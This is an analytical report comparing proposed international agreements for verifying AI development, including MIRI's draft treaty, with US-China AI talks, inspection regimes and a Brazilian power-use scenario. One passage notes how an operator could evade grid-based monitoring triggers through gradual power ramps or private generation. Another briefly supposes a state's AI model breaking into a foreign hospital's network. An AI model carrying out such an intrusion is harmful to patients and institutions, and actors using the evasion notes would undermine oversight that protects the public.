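Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it at home, where no provider checks how it is used. Regulators can monitor the developer before release but have no practical way to recall the copies afterward. The EU's AI Act accordingly places duties on the developer rather than on everyone who downloads the model. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. MIRI accepts that governments cannot stop people from using models that are already public, so its draft focuses on preventing large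 changes to them.

This works only while the public models are safe to run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. If that pattern holds and a frontier model can give real help with a biological weapon, regulators may have about a year before a comparable model can run on a home computer. They could use that time to tighten checks on DNA orders, which would protect people without monitoring their computers. They could also stop developers from releasing such models, but that would leave the most capable AI in the hands of a few companies and governments.

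### Watching only the largest data centres

The narrower alternative is to monitor a few large data centres and leave individuals alone. The largest known site has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, so even a threshold of 10,000 H100s would exempt nearly every university and small firm. Compute used for frontier training has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so regulators could raise the threshold along with it and keep monitoring only the leaders. This would give early warning of new dangers, because the leaders normally reach a capability first, but it would not stop others from reaching the same capability later with fewer chips.

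For many capabilities, a monitoring threshold that lets everyone catch up eventually would be acceptable if the delay was long enough to prepare defences. Software companies, for example, could use a new model to find and repair security flaws before most criminals had anything as good. MIRI doubts that defenders would always finish in time, and expects that for some weapons, possibly biological ones, attack will stay much cheaper than defence. If one successful attack could kill millions, a threshold that lets everyone catch up after two years only postpones the danger.

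How long the alternative lasts depends on the rate of progress. If a catastrophic model needs 100,000 H100s today and the requirement falls threefold each year, it would reach 1,000 chips, too few for satellites to find reliably, in about four years and 16 chips in about eight. If the requirement falls tenfold each year, it would reach 1,000 chips in two years and 16 in just under four. The alternative would fail sooner if developers learned to train large models across many small sites, if someone stole or published the weights of a dangerous model, or if a new kind of AI needed no specialised chips.

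None of these failures would automatically justify monitoring home computers. Governments could first restrict the materials an attacker needs, as Bostrom recommends for biotechnology, or limit the release of particular models. They could also make it hard to lower the threshold without public debate, for instance by requiring a new vote in parliament before monitoring reached equipment that individuals commonly own. The draft agreement would instead let its chief official lower the limits immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting posed a security risk. That might be necessary after a sudden breakthrough, but it could also make a university's servers illegal overnight.

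## Who would watch whom under the proposed AI agreements

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would jointly appoint the chief official, and either could stop the new limits from lasting beyond thirty days. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to far less. They had arranged to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but neither had given the other a right to check anything.

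### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* notes that Beijing announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had not yet issued a matching statement. The talks would be the first between the US and China on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

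After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the Chinese and US governments each published a text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each text describes a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but the Chinese text uses the term AI, while the White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the whole technology. MIRI's draft uses superintelligence much more narrowly, for an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Negotiators would have to define the term before anyone could say that a state had failed to report a "super intelligence incident".

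On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

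The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent counted their agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions among the main achievements of the trip. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

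None of these agreements includes verification. Governments will choose what to report through the incident channel, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warned in 2025 that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. A government whose model had broken into a foreign hospital's network might not report it, hoping that nobody would trace the attack. The military promise is more specific, but another state could confirm it only by examining records inside a command centre. Even then, an officer's two-second approval of a machine's plan might count as human involvement.

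The channel could still help a later agreement. If American intelligence learned of a Chinese incident from another source, officials could check whether Beijing had reported it, and China could do the same. After a few years each side would have some evidence of how candid the other had been.

### Four proposals

Researchers have suggested arrangements that go much further. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would create a coalition open to all states. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern it, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Shih and colleagues, a group of twelve that includes American and Chinese researchers, examine how the two countries could turn shared goals into claims that each can check, but they don't draft a treaty. They discuss three complementary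 approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala propose a new global organisation, modelled partly on the OPCW and partly on the body that monitors for nuclear tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would monitor how well each country regulates its own developers. Under the agreement, states whose regulation the agency had not certified could not import advanced chips.

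| | MIRI's draft | Shih and colleagues | Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs the rules? | The United States and China, each with a veto | The two governments, with help from researchers and companies | Presumably all members, as in the OPCW | National regulators, under common international standards |
| Who inspects? | The technical body, plus separate American and Chinese teams | Auditors, or anyone who can check a proof or a monitoring device | The organisation's own inspectors | National regulators, then the agency |
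| Whom do they inspect? | Every member with a large group of AI chips | Developers and data centres in the two countries | Members' data centres, especially the largest | The 5–10 largest developers, and the regulators themselves |
| Who can dispute a finding? | Any member, but the Council decides | A matter for the two governments to negotiate | Not specified | Presumably the state whose certificate is at risk |
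| What does leaving cost? | All large groups of chips, and the equipment for making them | A matter for the two governments to negotiate | Not specified | Imports of advanced chips |

### Who would write the rules

Ordinary members would have little influence under MIRI's draft. They could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore their recommendations, and an amendment would take effect for all members once the Council's members agreed to it. The Council could invite selected states to its debates without giving them a vote. All members could attend a review conference every three years. If Brazil were an ordinary member and disliked a new limit, it could complain, wait for the next conference or leave.

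Inspectors would want to watch Taiwan's chip factories closely, but its disputed status makes ordinary membership difficult. The draft points to Taiwan's existing nuclear arrangement as a solution. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement for AI would put some of the world's most important sites under inspection without giving Taiwan any say in the rules.

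Belfield's agency would start with a wider group. It would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, whose founding members were the United States, the EU and nine other countries, mostly American allies. China was not among them. The same paper also proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI together, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of that project. Chinese officials could reasonably object that the countries writing the standards would also be running the leading project. However, the agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give states without frontier developers a reason to join.

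A global organisation would have to revise its rules much more often than the OPCW, whose 1997 chemical weapons protocols still largely work, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe. If every revision needed a vote of more than a hundred governments, inspectors would often use outdated methods. If the technical staff could make revisions alone, members would have to accept duties they had not individually agreed to.

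Shih and colleagues start from a problem common to all the proposals, that many goals are too vague to verify. An inspector could not check for "minimum guardrails", for example, but could check a claim such as "no developer starts a training run above 10²⁶ operations without telling both governments". Whoever turns the goals into checkable claims decides much of what the agreement means. American and Chinese experts would probably trust a claim they had worked out together more than one that either side presented to the other.

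### Who would inspect whom

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would watch each other on roughly equal terms, and together they would watch everyone else. The technical body would have to pass them everything it learned, unfiltered, to support their own national verification. Other members would have no such right. They could use their own satellites and spies, but most have few of either.

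The two leading powers would also keep some protection from each other. A challenge inspection would need the consent of every Council member, so the United States could block one in Nevada and China could block one in Xinjiang. Neither Brazil nor Indonesia could block an inspection at home if Washington and Beijing both wanted it. Declared data centres would be under continuous monitoring whatever the Council decided, so the veto would matter most for suspected secret sites, which that monitoring would not cover. This seems to be the draft's most serious weakness as a deal between rivals, since each fears the other's secret sites most.

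Sensitive facilities could also receive fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated checks. This would help protect military secrets, but the states with the most military AI would benefit most.

The three approaches in Shih and colleagues' paper assign monitoring to different parties. On an ordinary reading of the terms, oversight means that auditors examine a developer's records and question its staff, proof means that the developer supplies evidence others can check by computer, and infrastructure means that chips or data centre equipment record what happens. A government would have to trust the auditors under oversight, the mathematics and software under proof, and whoever built the equipment under infrastructure.

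Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that the United States and China could prevent cheating on a deal to slow AI development by giving human auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. They disagree with sceptics who say that preventing cheating would need futuristic technology. Audits could start much sooner than a system of secure evaluation that neither side can tamper with. But the auditors would see the secrets that such a system is meant to hide, so a government would have to be very worried about AI, or very confident in the auditors, to accept the audits.

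Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala propose relying first on a Global AI Monitoring Network, which would collect data on electricity grids, semiconductor exports and cloud usage patterns, along with readings volunteered by operators. Inspectors would visit sites when the data looked odd or a member asked, and would visit the largest facilities routinely. The team borrows the idea from the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, which has a network of 337 facilities.

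A seismic station in one country can detect an explosion in another, but electricity grid data normally come from a utility in the country being monitored. A government that controls the utility could alter the data. Export records can help check these data because they come from the seller. A state that imported 50,000 chips would find it hard to explain why it reported only enough electricity use for 20,000.

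Under Belfield's proposal, each government would require its companies to give notice of large training runs, report how they use their data centres and submit to audits. The international agency's role would mostly be to check whether governments were enforcing these requirements properly. States might accept this more easily than foreign officials in their data centres, but a regulator that wanted to protect a national champion could give the agency incomplete records. The agency would later run its own trial audits and inspections, which would make such deception riskier.

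### Disputes and exits

The main advantage of the dispute procedure in MIRI's draft is its speed. A member with a concern would write to the suspected state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If the explanation did not satisfy the member, the Council would take over. It could demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes.

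A member with credible evidence could also take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council. Force would be a last resort, and members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met the draft's conditions. The Council would review each action afterwards, but its decisions need consensus. If the United States bombed a data centre by mistake, it could presumably block a finding against itself. The data centre's owner could not appeal to an independent court.

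A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and use that time to destroy its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or move them abroad to a place the Council approved. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions. MIRI's researchers accept that this is hard to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea from leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and building weapons. They suggest that the United States and China could install "killswitches" that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. These might deter either power from leaving, but they would also give each a way to cripple the other in an unrelated conflict.

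Belfield's penalty works more slowly. A state that lost its certificate could no longer import advanced chips, but it would keep those it already had. If chips last five years and a country's stock is evenly spread in age, it would still have 80% of them after a year and 40% after three. The penalty would hardly affect a country that makes its own chips. The United States controls much of the supply chain and China is building its own, so the states most able to develop dangerous AI would be affected least.

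The Uppsala proposal contains no terms for appeals or withdrawal. If the organisation it proposes copied the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member could leave after 90 days' notice and keep all its chips. States would find this much easier to accept than MIRI's terms, but it would reassure their neighbours much less.

### A rise in power use in Brazil

Brazil is a useful test case because it belongs to neither an American nor a Chinese bloc. Suppose a Brazilian data centre that normally draws 20 megawatts starts to draw 30, and nobody outside knows why. The extra power could run about 10,000 H100s. At the efficiency MIRI assumes, these would reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in its draft agreement, in about 28 hours. But the cause could easily be harmless, such as a new customer or a surge in traffic after another data centre failed.

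If Brazil had joined MIRI's coalition, inspectors or meters at the site would detect the rise almost immediately, and the technical body would tell Washington and Beijing. If it could not establish what the chips were doing, it could require the operator to switch them off. This power would be essential because 10,000 chips could complete four training runs at the limit in the five days the formal dispute procedure would give Brazil to explain itself. Brazil could object to the shutdown, but only the Council could overrule the technical body. The United States, by contrast, could veto a similar shutdown in Virginia.

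If Brazil had stayed outside the coalition, members would not have been allowed to sell it the chips, and a sudden load of this size would look much more suspicious. The Council could ask for information, and members could impose sanctions or, in the worst case, attack. Brazil could not use the coalition's dispute procedure to defend itself.

An arrangement between the United States and China of the kind Shih and colleagues discuss would bind Brazil only if Brazil chose to take part. If an American or Chinese company ran the site, its government could ask the company for an explanation, and the two governments could discuss it over their incident channel. Auditors could still visit after the rise and question the staff, but proofs would usually depend on records the operator had made at the time, and monitoring equipment would help only if someone had installed it beforehand. With the right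 records, the operator could satisfy both governments without letting either inside.

Under the Uppsala team's plan, the rise would show up in the grid data and could trigger an inspection automatically. No government would have to accuse Brazil first, so none could protect it by staying silent. The same trigger would apply to a site in Virginia or Guizhou. For a state without powerful allies, this is probably the most attractive feature of any of the four proposals.

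The number of inspectors needed would depend heavily on where the organisation set the trigger for an alarm. Suppose the network covered 1,000 data centres, and each had a 1% chance in any week of a harmless rise in power use large enough to set off an alarm. The organisation would face about 520 false alarms a year. If teams of five spent a week on each, it would need about 58 full-time inspectors, more than half as many as the OPCW has. A less sensitive trigger that cut the chance to 0.1% would reduce that to about six, but it would be easier to evade. If it responded only to jumps of 20% in a week, an operator could raise its power use by 5% a week and double it in just over 14 weeks. An operator with its own gas turbines might not appear in the grid data.

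Brazil's own regulator would act first under Belfield's proposal. It could compare the power use with the number of chips on the international register and ask the operator what it was running. If the register listed 30,000 chips, the operator might just have switched on some idle ones. If it listed 20,000, the regulator would need to find out where the rest had come from. The agency would step in if the regulator ignored the problem or gave an unconvincing answer. Brazil could then lose its certificate, which would hurt every Brazilian company that needed new chips but would not stop the suspicious chips already running.

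A secret training run would therefore be hardest to hide under MIRI's draft, because monitors would already be on site. Brazil would have the least influence over what happened next under that draft, and the most under Belfield's proposal. But if Brazil's government were behind the run, the first investigator under Belfield's proposal would work for that same government.

### Starting with two powers or with many

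One argument for starting with the United States and China is that most leading developers of frontier AI are there, so a deal between the two could cover most of the danger. Bilateral arms control agreements have also tended to have stricter inspections than multilateral ones. MIRI's researchers add that an agreement is easier to adapt when few states have to approve each change, which matters because AI is changing quickly.

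Recent politics also favours an agreement between two powers. At Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But their governments had already created a bilateral dialogue and an incident channel. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies also asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Choussat and Khoja report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

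These signs are fairly weak. According to BigGo Finance, Trump also said that he would not allow strong regulations to control AI, and a strict treaty with China would be one. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened limits on chip sales to China. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Given these views, the administration may accept a hotline long before it accepts inspectors.

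A deal between two powers might also not last long unless other countries joined. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two powers would then have to persuade or force the rest of the world to join.

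Advocates of starting with many states argue that other states would be easier to persuade if they had helped write the rules. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a neutral secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Brazil and Indonesia have seen nuclear inspections fall mostly on states without nuclear weapons, so they have reason to be wary of an AI agreement that two powers designed for everyone.

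But a global negotiation could take a very long time. Belfield expects building the institutions in his proposal may take years or decades. He hopes access to chips will attract members, but this would work less well if buyers had another supplier. States are already forming groups. China agreed on AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July, according to Asia Times. If these countries joined a Chinese-led arrangement and American allies joined Belfield's, the world could end up with two sets of inspectors who did not recognise each other's findings.

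One possible compromise is for the United States and China to start and other countries to join later. In the staged plan attached to MIRI's draft, the two powers would first make joint declarations and exchange confidential information each year on their most important AI systems and the locations of their data centres. Other countries could then use the same reporting forms, and binding limits would follow. MIRI's researchers call this a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation. The incident channel resembles one of the plan's early steps, but the two governments have not announced any exchange of data centre locations.

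A consensus rule that suits two Council members can work badly for more. Suppose each member has an independent 10% chance of blocking a justified inspection. With two members, 81% of justified inspections would go ahead. With ten, only 35% would. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's three-quarters rule, eight of the ten would have to vote against an inspection to stop it. The United States and China would therefore have to give up their vetoes as the Council grew, and neither would have much reason to do so once the agreement was working in its favour.

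The founding text could address this in advance by ending the consensus rule for challenge inspections once a certain number of states had joined, and by guaranteeing the newcomers some seats on the Council. It could also give every member the same inspection reports from the first day, with only genuine secrets removed. Washington and Beijing would probably resist these terms, but they would have more reason to agree while they still needed other countries to join.
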